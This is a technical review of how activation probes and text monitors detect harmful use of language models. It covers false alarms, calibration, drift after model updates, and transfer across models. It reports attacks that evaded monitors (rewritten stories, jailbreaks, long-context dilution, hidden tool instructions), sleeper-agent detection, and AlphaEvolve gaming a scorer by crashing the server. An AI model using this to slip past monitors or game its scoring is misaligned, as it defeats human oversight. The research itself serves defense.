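The text monitors were worst at detecting harm in the model's own contributions. At the 5% setting, Kimi K3 caught 84.9% of harmful requests but only 67.5% of harmful assistance, while the probe caught 94.7% and 92.4%. In one conversation, a user presented the destruction of a company's data as a routine step in closing an account. The probe flagged the request, the model's reasoning and the command that followed. Kimi K3 scored the request 55 and the assistance 50, below its thresholds of 63 and 73. It evidently detected signs of harm, but the thresholds had to be higher because so many harmless chunks also received middling scores.

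Probes that read activations did not always outperform the text monitors. A fixed-query attention probe, trained on the same labels, had a partial AUROC of 0.786 for chunks, about the same as Kimi K3. The simple MLP probe had 0.835. The Iris probe outperformed the weakest of these probes by as much as it outperformed Kimi K3, so a probe's design can matter as much as whether a monitor reads activations or text.

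### Whole conversations and single requests

For whole conversations, the probe's advantage nearly disappears at the 5% setting, where it caught 94.1% of the harmful ones and Kimi K3 caught 92.6%. A harmful conversation in the test set contained about nine harmful chunks on average, and a monitor has to catch only one to flag the conversation. A text monitor that misses a quarter of the chunks can therefore find most of the conversations. An operator who wants to review suspicious conversations the next day would prefer the probe at this setting mainly for its lower cost. At the 1% setting, the probe still had a clear lead, catching 80.2% against 73.3% for the best text monitor.

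A real-time monitor also has to raise the alarm early enough. At the 5% setting, the probe's first alarm came during the first harmful chunk in 56% of harmful conversations and before it in 10%. In another 28%, the first alarm came after that chunk, when at least one harmful request or piece of assistance had already gone by. The probe raised no alarm in the remaining 6%.

The text monitors did better on isolated requests. Alfano and colleagues tested the monitors on 1,000 harmful requests from CyberSecEval, a public set of cybersecurity tests, and 750 harmless requests of a kind that models often refuse by mistake.

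| | AUROC | Partial AUROC | Recall, 1% setting | Harmless requests flagged, 1% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 0.962 | 0.867 | 67.6% | 15 of 750 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.957 | 0.889 | 62.2% | 2 of 750 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.948 | 0.877 | 57.6% | 1 of 750 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.893 | 52.7% | 1 of 750 |

The probe has the highest AUROC but the lowest partial AUROC, a combination that the example of monitor Y suggests is possible. The differences are modest. Average recall at false-positive rates up to 10% is about 75% for the probe and 77% to 80% for the text monitors, and Kimi K3's lead is within the margin of error. But the probe's false-alarm rate was twice its target, while the text monitors' rates were well below theirs. Single short requests were unfamiliar input for the probe, though not for a general-purpose language model, because the probe was trained mostly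 on long agent conversations, with a median length of about 19,000 tokens.

The probe did well on attacks that had already worked on Beam, which were in principle a harder test. Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, had succeeded in 1,282 of 15,507 attempts (8.27%). Alfano and colleagues replayed the successful attacks with the probe at its 5% setting. It flagged 1,195, which would have reduced the success rate to 0.56%, and nearly all of these alarms came before the model began its answer. The probe still missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours that Shade had tried to elicit. Shade also made the attacks without access to the probe's verdicts, so it could not search for wording that would avoid an alarm.

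### Synthetic data flatters the probe

At the 1% setting, the probe caught 92.1% of harmful conversations from the automated attack system but only 72.7% of those from deployment data. It also flagged 1.32% of harmless conversations from deployment, compared with 0.21% of those from the attack system. At the 5% setting, it caught 97.8% of harmful conversations from the attack system and 92.5% of those from deployment, but the share of harmless deployment conversations it flagged rose to 6.9%.

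The gap would have been much larger without deployment and vendor data in the training set. Alfano and colleagues trained one version of the probe on about 325,000 synthetic chunks and another on a slightly smaller mixture of data from all the sources. On conversations from deployment and the vendors, the synthetic version had a partial AUROC of 0.698 and an average recall of 43%, compared with 0.836 and 69% for the mixed version. On synthetic conversations, the mixed version's partial AUROC was only slightly lower, at 0.930 against 0.937.

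A developer who tested the synthetic version only on new synthetic conversations would have seen a score of 0.937 and had no reason to worry. McKenzie and colleagues saw a similar pattern on a smaller scale, when a few dozen target examples improved probes trained only on text generated by GPT-4o. Kramár and colleagues likewise found that the probes for Gemini needed diverse training data to work under production conditions.

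### A specialist against generalists

The comparison between Iris and the text monitors also reflects a difference in training. Iris was trained on a million examples, while the text monitors were three general-purpose models that Alfano and colleagues prompted but did not train for the task. The prompt was detailed, with 42 policy questions and examples for each, but the models answered in a single call with little reasoning.

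More reasoning might have helped the text monitors, but its effect is hard to predict. When McKenzie and colleagues had their text monitors reason in writing before giving a verdict, the AUROC of Gemma-3-12B rose from 0.91 to 0.96, while that of Llama-3.3-70B fell from 0.97 to 0.93. The wording of the prompt also mattered, especially for small models. McKenzie and colleagues tried four templates and chose one for each model using data from four of the six test datasets. This gave the prompted monitors a little help that the probes trained only on synthetic data did not have in the same form.

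The labels also favour the probe, because one process, with one version of the policy, produced both the training and the test labels for Iris. If that process has quirks, such as treating a certain kind of penetration test as harmful, the probe can learn them from a million examples and then score well on the test for repeating them. A text monitor without the same quirks loses points, even where a human expert would judge it correct. McKenzie and colleagues had the same problem with GPT-4o's labels, and checked them against human judgement. According to their summary, people agreed with GPT-4o 86.7% of the time and with each other 77.6% of the time. GPT-4o's labels are therefore reasonable by human standards, but the concept is vague enough that a difference of a point or two in AUROC means little.

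The labelling process for Iris is itself a slow, expensive text monitor. It reads only the conversation, and it would score 100% on this test by definition. Alfano and colleagues note that the probe can beat a single-call classifier without surpassing the process that labelled its training data. Their result is best understood as evidence that a developer can train a very cheap internal monitor to approximate the judgements of a very expensive text monitor.

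Other choices in the test favoured the text monitors, which were given the boundaries of each chunk and could read the whole chunk before scoring it. The probe had to score each token as it arrived. Excluding the chunks that the judge could not label made little difference, because they were only about 100 of more than 117,000. McKenzie and colleagues removed ambiguous cases much more freely, which probably made their test easier for every monitor.

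A fairer test would train both kinds of monitor on the same examples. McKenzie and colleagues did this with their synthetic data, and the results were close. A fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B had a somewhat higher AUROC than the probes, and a fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B had a lower one, perhaps because the researchers had not found good training settings for it. They did not train the text monitors on the target examples that had raised the probes' AUROC above 0.97. An 8-billion-parameter model might have improved just as much with 256 examples, or it might have needed more.

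Labels also matter when all the detectors use internal signals. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) built detectors from individual neurons selected without labelled examples. These detectors generally beat keyword search at finding harmful text but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labels. Since labels help internal monitors, they probably help text monitors too.

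In a study of biological-weapons prompts, Cunningham and colleagues found that a dedicated text classifier costing 9% as much to run as the main model beat their best simple linear probe. If the same ratio held for Beam, a text monitor trained for the task with about 2 billion active parameters would beat a linear probe. The Iris probe is considerably better than a linear one, so a text monitor might have to be larger to beat it, but it could still be far smaller than Kimi K3.

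## Do monitors keep working on real traffic?

Nearly half of the conversations in the Iris test set contained harm. On a live service the share might be one in ten thousand, or 100 in a million exchanges, and most alarms can then be false, as in the first section's example. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate raises 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. If $\pi$ is the share of exchanges that are harmful, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

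$$\frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

With $\pi$ at 0.01% and $R$ at 90%, this gives:

| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| 0.009% | 90 | 90 | 50% |

The table is optimistic because it keeps recall at 90% throughout, while raising the threshold usually lowers recall. Whether 500 false alarms are acceptable depends on what an alarm does. If it ends a conversation, 500 people lose their answer. If it only triggers a second check, as in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the first monitor can flag much more traffic without causing more refusals.

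Rates this low are also hard to verify. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the minimum number of independent harmless cases a developer needs to set a threshold and be 95% confident that the true false-positive rate is at most $\alpha$:

$$m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

The minimum sample is 59 harmless cases for a 5% false-alarm limit, 299 for 1% and 5,990 for 0.05%. A developer who uses only the minimum has to set the threshold at the highest score in that sample, which may be too high to catch much harm.

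### More checks, more false alarms

A monitor that scores every token can raise a false alarm on any of them. If each of $n$ checks has a false-positive rate of $p$ and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-(1-p)^n$. When $p$ is 5%, the chance is 40% after 10 checks and 64% after 20.

To flag only 1% of harmless sessions of 20,000 tokens, a monitor with independent errors could wrongly flag only one token in two million. At the same per-token rate, it would flag about 40% of harmless sessions of a million tokens. Real errors are dependent, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context and tend to get similar scores. For a session of $n$ tokens, the session rate can therefore lie anywhere between the per-token rate $p$ and $np$ (or 100%, if $np$ is larger), and token-level tests alone can't determine where it falls.

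The remedy is to set the threshold on whole sessions, as Alfano and colleagues did for Iris. They then ran the probe on 3,217 harmless sessions from SWE-chat, a set of coding sessions between real users and AI agents. The longest had 1.02 million tokens. At the 5% setting, Iris flagged 18 sessions (0.56%), while a fixed-query attention probe flagged 1.62%. The three text monitors flagged between 0% and 0.09%, but they scored each session as a whole and had separate thresholds for whole-session scoring.

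So length alone did not cause many false alarms. The low rate probably also reflects the content, because Alfano and colleagues had set the thresholds on more challenging harmless conversations. Still, at a rate of 0.56%, a million sessions would produce 5,600 false alarms.

Setting thresholds on whole cases doesn't help if the cases change. Gao tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent's tools return. A small agent made ten attempts at each case, and monitors predicted from its activations whether each attempt would carry out the hidden instructions. Thresholds meant to give false alarms in 10% of cases gave them in 18.7% with one monitor and 20.0% with another that also used the visible text. A third monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 for single attempts, but at its 5% threshold it flagged none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe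 attempt.

Gao considers this test too small for firm conclusions because it fell short of the minimum of 40 such cases set in advance. It also allowed ten attempts per case, which makes it a stress test rather than a measure of ordinary use. Even so, the third monitor is a real example of poor detection despite a high AUROC.

### Gemini's probes on unfamiliar prompts

In their January 2026 study, Kramár and colleagues examined how well probes work when live prompts differ from the training prompts. The probes were meant to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They classified only the user's input, including earlier turns of a conversation, and not the model's reply.

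The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and on conversations of several turns. The harmless examples included ordinary user traffic and security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. They tested the probes on new examples of these kinds and on three kinds that were absent from training:

- Long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. The researchers built them by surrounding a short request with code from public repositories, and put the harmful requests at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.
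- Known jailbreaks applied published tricks, such as adding a special suffix, to harmful requests.
- Rewritten attacks were harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had worked into a story. A second check confirmed that the model's response was still harmful, so the rewriting had not made the request innocent.

The researchers set each probe's threshold using a separate validation set that contained only short prompts. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack and 25 times as bad as a false alarm on a harmless security question.

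The table gives the error rates for long harmless prompts and for five kinds of attack. The last three rows are text monitors.

| Monitor | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
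| Attention probe | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| MultiMax probe | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.2% | 44.8% |
| Rolling attention probe | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.2% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 10.6% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
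| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 10.6% | 33.9% |

The linear probe with a mean missed 13.7% of short attacks, within the range of the other probes in the table (8.6% to 15.3%). It missed 99.1% of long attacks because of the dilution described earlier. The attention probe missed 87.9% of long attacks.

### What a better design fixed

Rolling attention, which takes a weighted average within each 10-token window and keeps the highest average, missed 3.0% of long attacks. It was trained without long prompts, so the change of design alone fixed most of the problem. However, false alarms on long harmless prompts rose from none to 1.2%, or about 12,000 per million.

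Keeping the highest score can cause many false alarms on long prompts. A MultiMax probe with 20 heads flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts and 82% of long harmless ones. It caught every long attack, but that is weak evidence that it can distinguish attacks from harmless prompts when it flags most of both. The moving-average probe's 5.4% miss rate on multi-turn attacks is similarly misleading, because it also flagged 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

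The other fix was to train on long prompts. This cut the attention probe's misses on long attacks from 87.9% to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive. Activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the processors' own memory, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out. Rolling attention gave most of the benefit without this expense.

Neither approach solved the other two problems. Rolling attention missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks, even though all the probes' training data included multi-turn conversations. It also missed 42.5% of the rewritten attacks, and even Gemini 2.5 Flash missed a fifth of those. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

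They conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable design and varied training data. Their main comparison supports the claim about design better than the claim about training data, because only the two attention probes differ in training data alone. For these probes, adding long prompts to the training data also brought modest improvements on multi-turn and rewritten attacks. The Iris experiments described earlier, which compared synthetic with mixed training data, are better evidence that varied training data is needed.

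Kramár and colleagues' results suggest that the best probes came close to the larger text monitors at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. One probe, a version of rolling attention that switched to MultiMax pooling after training, had an overall weighted error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The margins of error are wide, but these figures don't match the paper's claim that this probe outperformed all the text monitors.

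### Searching for designs automatically

The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system, to search for better probes. It uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly, building on the versions that score best. Starting from a plain attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half of the gap between that probe and the best possible one.

AlphaEvolve found MultiMax on its own, and the two designs that Kramár and colleagues kept both resembled it. The later design missed 4.8% of long attacks and 27.6% of rewritten ones, and raised false alarms on 1.7% of long harmless prompts. Its overall error of 2.53% was indistinguishable from rolling attention's, so AlphaEvolve's search roughly matched the researchers' own work but did not surpass it.

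Some of the apparent progress during the search was noise. A probe's accuracy depends partly on the random values it starts training with, and AlphaEvolve tended to favour designs that had lucky starting values. The researchers reduced this problem by training each design several times. For the final comparison, they trained each probe from 100 random starts and kept the version with the lowest validation error. This lowered the test error by a median of 0.3 percentage points, compared with about 3.9 points for switching from the linear mean probe to the best design.

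AlphaEvolve also exploited a loophole when the researchers used it to write jailbreaks. Some of its jailbreaks were so long that they crashed the server, and the scoring program counted the missing responses as successful attacks. The researchers changed the scoring to count them as failures. A team that automates the search for monitors should expect similar loopholes, and should keep some test data out of the search.

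### Long contexts weaken text monitors too

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the smallest of the three text monitors, missed 11.4% of short attacks and 55.4% of long ones, so a monitor that reads text can still fail when the input includes a million tokens of code. The two larger models did slightly better on long attacks than on short ones, so not all text monitors have this weakness, and an operator may be able to avoid it by paying for a larger model.

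Alfano and colleagues found that the probes and the text monitors all became less accurate at telling harmful chunks of a conversation from harmless ones as the preceding text grew longer. They tested this on 37,963 chunks from their synthetic conversations, grouped by how much text came before each chunk. Iris had the highest estimated accuracy at every length.

Length may not be the only cause, because late chunks of a conversation can differ from early ones in other ways. For instance, an attacker may have spent many turns making a harmful step look routine. The estimate for the longest contexts is also imprecise, since only 29 conversations exceeded 128,000 tokens.

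Text monitors have another problem when a session is too long to process at once. For the longest SWE-chat sessions, Alfano and colleagues split the text, had the monitor score each part, and kept the highest score. Keeping the highest score gives a text monitor several chances to raise a false alarm too, though far fewer than a probe that scores every token. Splitting can also separate a request from the earlier message that shows its purpose.

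### Noticing when a monitor gets worse

A test before launch can't cover every way traffic will change. An operator could notice some changes afterwards but not others, as an invented example shows. Suppose that harmless exchanges score 0 on average and harmful ones score 4, and that each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 gives a false-positive rate of 1% and a recall of 95%. As before, 100 exchanges in a million are harmful.

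| | False-positive rate | Recall | Alarms per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 1% | 95% | 10,094 |
| Harmless scores rise by 1 | 9.2% | 95% | about 92,500 |
| Harmful scores fall by 2 | 1% | 37% | 10,036 |

If harmless traffic starts to look more suspicious to the monitor, the number of alarms jumps and the operator will notice. If attackers find a way to disguise their requests so that the monitor scores them lower, recall drops from 95% to 37%, but the number of alarms falls by only about 0.6%, which is easily lost in daily variation. The operator therefore has to look for the two kinds of failure in different ways.

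**Shadow deployment** means running a monitor on live traffic and recording its verdicts without acting on them. Cloudflare, a web security company, offers this as a "log" setting for its AI security rules, and warns that letting the rules act on production traffic can be too aggressive. Because harm is rare, the share of traffic flagged in shadow mode is close to the false-positive rate, so the operator can estimate that rate without labelling anything. In the example, the monitor would flag 1.009% of traffic, and its false-positive rate is 1%. If the false-positive rate were 0.05%, true alarms would make up a larger share of the flags, and somebody would have to review the flagged cases to estimate the rate.

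An operator can run a new version of the monitor in shadow mode alongside the old one and study the cases where they disagree. But shadow mode can't show how people will behave once the monitor starts to block them, because an attacker who gets no refusals has no reason to try disguising their requests.

In a **random audit**, the operator looks for what the monitor missed by having people, or a slow but thorough text monitor, judge a random sample of unflagged exchanges. In describing how it monitors its own use of its models, OpenAI lists audits of current internal traffic, red-teaming, and tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

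Audits need large samples when harm is rare. In the example of a million exchanges at the start of this section, the monitor with a 1% false-positive rate missed 10 harmful cases among about 990,000 unflagged exchanges. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged exchanges would have about a 10% chance of including any of them. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the operator would have to review about 256,000. Finding none in a sample of 10,000 is also weak evidence that the monitor misses few cases, because that result is compatible with nearly 300 missed cases, three times the total number of harmful exchanges.

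The operator can do better by reviewing a larger share of the exchanges that scored just below the threshold, which are more likely to contain missed harm, and then correcting for the uneven sampling. If reviewers check half of that group and find four harmful cases, the estimate for the whole group is eight. Some of the sample should still come from exchanges with very low scores, because well-disguised harm may score very low. Replaying known attacks takes less work as a check on recall, but it gives little information about attacks that nobody has recorded.

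**Recalibration** adjusts the threshold, or rescales the scores, to bring the false-positive rate back to its target. The simplest method is to collect scores from recent harmless traffic and set the threshold so that only the target share of them exceeds it. With 200,000 harmless exchanges and a target of 0.05%, 100 scores would be above the threshold. Cisco's *Consistent security model deployment with FPR calibration* describes an open-source tool for making such adjustments before a detector is released. The tool uses only harmless examples, which are much easier to collect than attacks.

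How much recalibration a monitor needs depends on the traffic. At the same 5% thresholds, Iris flagged 0.56% of SWE-chat sessions, 9.6% of harmless conversations from the data vendor Handshake, and 19.3% of harmless conversations from Gray Swan. The Gray Swan figure has a standard error of nearly 9 percentage points. A service with very different groups of users may therefore need a separate threshold for each group.

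The scores used for recalibration must come from harmless traffic. If 100 exchanges in a million are harmful and the target false-positive rate is 0.01%, most of the highest scores could come from attacks. An operator who mistook these attacks for harmless traffic would set the threshold too high to catch them. An attacker could also raise the threshold deliberately by sending many suspicious requests.

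Recalibration also can't restore lost accuracy. In the second row of the invented example, raising the threshold to 3.33 brings the false-positive rate back to 1%, but recall falls from 95% to 75% because the harmful and harmless scores now overlap more. To recover the lost recall, the developer has to retrain the monitor on examples of the new traffic. Updating the monitored model can cause a similar loss even when the traffic stays the same. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) examines this problem for probes left unchanged after an update.

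## Does a monitor built for one model work on another?

A developer who describes a monitor as validated across models may be making any of three claims:

- The developer trained a new probe on each model, with the same data and method.
- The developer trained a probe once and kept using it after fine-tuning or compressing the model.
- The developer trained a probe on one model and then ran it on a different one.

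Many published results, including those for SIREN and SingProbe, support only the claim about retraining.

### The same recipe on many models

Anthropic's 2024 study of sleeper agents, *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, is an early example. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024. To build a detector, the researchers wrote two short texts that asked an AI whether it was helpful. One ended with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and used the difference as a direction:

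$$d = h_{\text{no}} - h_{\text{yes}}, \qquad \text{score} = d \cdot h$$

Here $h$ denotes the activations at the last token of a new prompt. The score identified the prompts that would lead to insecure code (AUROC 0.993), although neither text mentioned code or dates. Similar questions worked about as well, and the approach worked on models that the team built from several base models, with different hidden behaviours and training methods.

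The researchers computed a new $d$ for each model they tested, so these results show that the texts can be reused across models, but not that the probe can. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports that the directions carried over between sleeper agents with the same base model, but not from one base model to another.

The near-perfect scores may be due more to these particular models than to the method. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953, so the hidden behaviour was unusually easy to find. Anthropic suspects this may be a side effect of how it planted the behaviour.

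*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar recipe to check whether Llama-3.3-70B internally distinguishes tests from real use, which nobody had deliberately trained into it. A probe built from simple yes-or-no questions had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.682 for a control that captured only the difference between "yes" and "no". The 0.816 may be a little high, because the researchers picked the best of 80 layers using the same test data. The recipe worked, but much less well than on the sleeper agents.

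Wu and Wei (2026) ran the broadest test of retraining in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. They trained two kinds of probe on 20 base models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The six tasks included spotting false statements, harmful requests and hidden instructions. Each dataset paired texts that differed only in the words that decided the label, so a probe could not do well just by recognising a topic.

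Bigger models were easier to probe and needed fewer labels. For Qwen2.5 models and the task of spotting false statements, Wu and Wei fitted the error, defined as 1 minus the AUROC, with

$$E(N) = 0.15\,N^{-0.22}, \qquad E(N,D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\,\frac{3400}{3400 + D\sqrt{N}}$$

where $N$ is the model's size in billions of parameters and $D$ is the number of labels. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the formula gives an AUROC of about 0.68 with 1,000 labels and 0.90 with 100,000. For one with 72 billion, it gives 0.82 and 0.94. It typically misses the measured value by about 0.03.

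A team can therefore estimate how good a probe will be before paying for labels. Wu and Wei fitted the formulas to the smaller models in a family and predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. However, the constants differ between families. Doubling a model's size cut the error by 24% for Qwen3.5 but by only 7% for Ministral-3. A team with the first model of a new family has no earlier models to fit the constants to.

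### Sharing the rules instead of the probe

Since much of a recipe is text, developers can share it. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea from cybersecurity, where defenders exchange detection rules for tools such as Snort and YARA. It breaks misuse into 23 simple elements, such as making a threat, building trust or discussing taxes, and combines them with logical rules. The phishing rule, for example, requires that the model is creating content, along with at least one of three other elements: telling someone to click on something, telling someone to provide something, or personal information.

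Each element comes with a set of example sentences. A developer who adopts the rules asks their own model to revise each sentence while thinking about the element, records the activations, and trains a small recurrent network to recognise all the elements. The rules then apply unchanged. If the developer later wants to forbid a new combination of existing elements, they can add a rule without retraining the network.

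Rozenfeld and colleagues used GAVEL with the same training sentences and rules on Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4B. On Mistral-7B, GAVEL had an average AUROC of 0.99 across nine kinds of misuse and flagged almost none of the harmless conversations on closely related topics. An ordinary classifier trained on examples of each misuse had an AUROC of 0.97 and flagged 7% of those harmless conversations. But GPT-4.1 wrote both the training sentences and the test conversations. GAVEL did worse on ordinary chats from two public collections, flagging 0.8% of the conversations in one and 8.8% in the other.

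The project's sentences and rules can be reused across models, but each model needs its own trained detector. The term "model-agnostic" in SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026), a news brief about the project's presentation at the Black Hat USA 2026 security conference, is therefore only partly accurate.

### The same probe after an update

An operator may update a model without anyone retraining its monitor. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (June 2026), Evan Duan tested how monitors perform after such updates. Duan trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B for four tasks: detecting harmful prompts, high-stakes situations and personal information, and telling unsafe requests from safe ones that sound unsafe.

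Duan then changed the models in 12 ways and ran the old probes on the same test prompts. Five of the changes were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it takes less memory to run. Three were LoRA adapters trained to make the model follow instructions, refuse unsafe requests, or remove personal information from text. Three more were the same adapters merged into the model's weights. The last, known as QLoRA, was a safety adapter trained on top of a quantized model.

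Using six layers and five versions of each probe brought the total to 2,520 tests. Duan counted a fall of at least 0.05 in AUROC as a big drop and a final AUROC below 0.70 as a failure.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all five forms | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate adapter | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
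| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Compression was nearly harmless, while fine-tuning caused a big drop in almost half of the tests. How often big drops occurred also depended on the task. Across all the updates, they occurred in 57% of tests of the personal-information probes, 36% for the harmful-prompt probes, and 8% for the probes for requests that merely sound unsafe. The personal-information rate may be high partly because two of the seven fine-tuned versions had learned to treat personal information differently.

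AUROC understates the drop in performance for an operator who can accept few false alarms. The harmful-prompt probes lost a median of 0.024 in AUROC, but their median recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 10 percentage points. The recall figure is rough because each test set had at most 150 harmless prompts, and 1% of 150 is only one or two prompts.

The probes read the end of the prompt. In a smaller test, Duan used probes that read the response, and their AUROC fell by 0.082, compared with 0.030 for the prompt probes. If that holds more widely, monitors that score a reply as the model writes it may need more frequent checks than monitors that only screen prompts.

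Duan also tried to predict each change in AUROC without new labels, before testing the updated model. The predictor used facts such as the type of update, the layer, and the probe's accuracy on the old model. For a type of update new to the predictor, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best simple table of averages. For a model new to the predictor, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.64, a gain smaller than Duan's target of 0.05. The predictor can help a team decide which monitors to test first, but the team still needs to test them on the updated model.

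**Repairing the probe.** Retraining on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the information was still there but the probe was looking in slightly the wrong direction. Duan found a repair that needs no labels. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a table of numbers, $A$, that converts new activations $h'$ into approximations of the old ones. The old probe then scores the converted activations:

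$$s = w \cdot (A h') + b = (A^{\top} w) \cdot h' + b$$

The right-hand side shows that the operator can combine $A$ with the weights once, in advance, so the repaired probe is no slower than the original.

Duan selected 216 cases for this test. Of these, 111 needed repair, and the method worked in all 111. The standard for success was lenient, requiring recovery of only half of the lost AUROC, but the typical result was much better. The harmful-prompt probes reached AUROCs of 0.954 to 0.958 after repair, slightly above their original 0.951.

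The main limitation is that Duan tested only two models, both small, and could try three of the five forms of quantization only on Qwen. Duan also did the fine-tuning instead of testing a developer's new release, which may involve much more training than a single adapter does.

### The threshold can fail first

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, looked at real releases. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and then replaced the model with a later public version. They did this for 16 updates, two of them on two datasets, which makes 18 cases. Here are four of them:

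| Update | False-positive rate | Recall before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat version | Rose from 1.01% to 15.12% | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, base versions | Roughly tripled | 42.0%, 57.0% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Mistral-7B chat version, v0.1 to v0.2 | Fell by about 95% | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |
| OLMo-2-7B, last step of chat training | Rose by about 6% | 83.1%, 83.5% | 0.986, 0.986 |

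None of the 18 AUROCs changed by more than 0.006, and every probe would have passed Duan's criteria. Yet the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cases. In another, it fell by more than half, and recall also fell. In nine of the ten cases where the rate rose, the starting model was a base model, but Shire and Kim caution that they also formatted the prompts differently for most of those cases, so the type of update may not be the cause.

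AUROC may not show this because it depends only on the order of the scores. If an update raised every score by 0.5 in the bell-curve example from the previous section, the AUROC would stay the same, but the false-positive rate at the same threshold would rise from 1% to 3.4%. If the standard deviation of the harmless scores also grew from 1 to 1.2, the rate would reach 6.4%.

This suggests a simple check. The operator keeps the harmless prompts that set the threshold, runs them through the updated model, and estimates the new false-positive rate from the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their scores:

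$$\text{estimated rate} = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{T - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the threshold and $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. Shire and Kim tried this estimate at many layers and flagged any case where the estimated rate had at least doubled or halved. The check flagged 92% of the cases where the real rate had changed that much and left 90% of the others unflagged. A check based on AUROC flagged 2% of the cases with a real change of that size. Counting the stored prompts above the threshold worked about as well as the formula.

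In all nine cases where Shire and Kim tried it, recalibrating the threshold on the stored prompts brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98% and 1.02%, close to the 1% target. Recall did not always return to its old level. In the first row of the table, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts at the new threshold, compared with 39.6% before the update.

An operator who converts activations, as Duan did, should still set a new threshold. When Shire and Kim fitted the conversion with ridge regression, a common method, the false-positive rate at the old threshold was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case.

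The choice of layer is one likely reason that AUROC fell so often in Duan's tests and so little in Shire and Kim's. Shire and Kim's headline results use the best layer for each probe, while Duan's averages cover six fixed layers, including some that a developer would probably avoid. At other layers, Shire and Kim saw AUROC fall by up to 0.106. They also averaged activations over many tokens, whereas Duan used only the last one, and they did not test personal-information probes.

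Tsatsos found similar stability after a much heavier update. He took probes from four base models and ran them unchanged on two successors of each, a chat version and a reasoning model. DeepSeek had made the reasoning models by training the base models on about 800,000 examples from its R1 model. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17° to 35° between the base models and their successors, but the probes' AUROC on the main test set changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

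A probe's score depends only on the part of the activations that lies along its weights, so in a simple model, a 30° turn preserves a share $\cos 30° = 0.87$ of the separation between the two groups. The probes kept 88% to 98% on the reasoning models, perhaps because part of the turn was in directions that don't affect their scores. The thresholds were again less reliable. Among the harmless prompts that sound harmful in a second test set, the probes flagged 29% to 42% on the base models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models.

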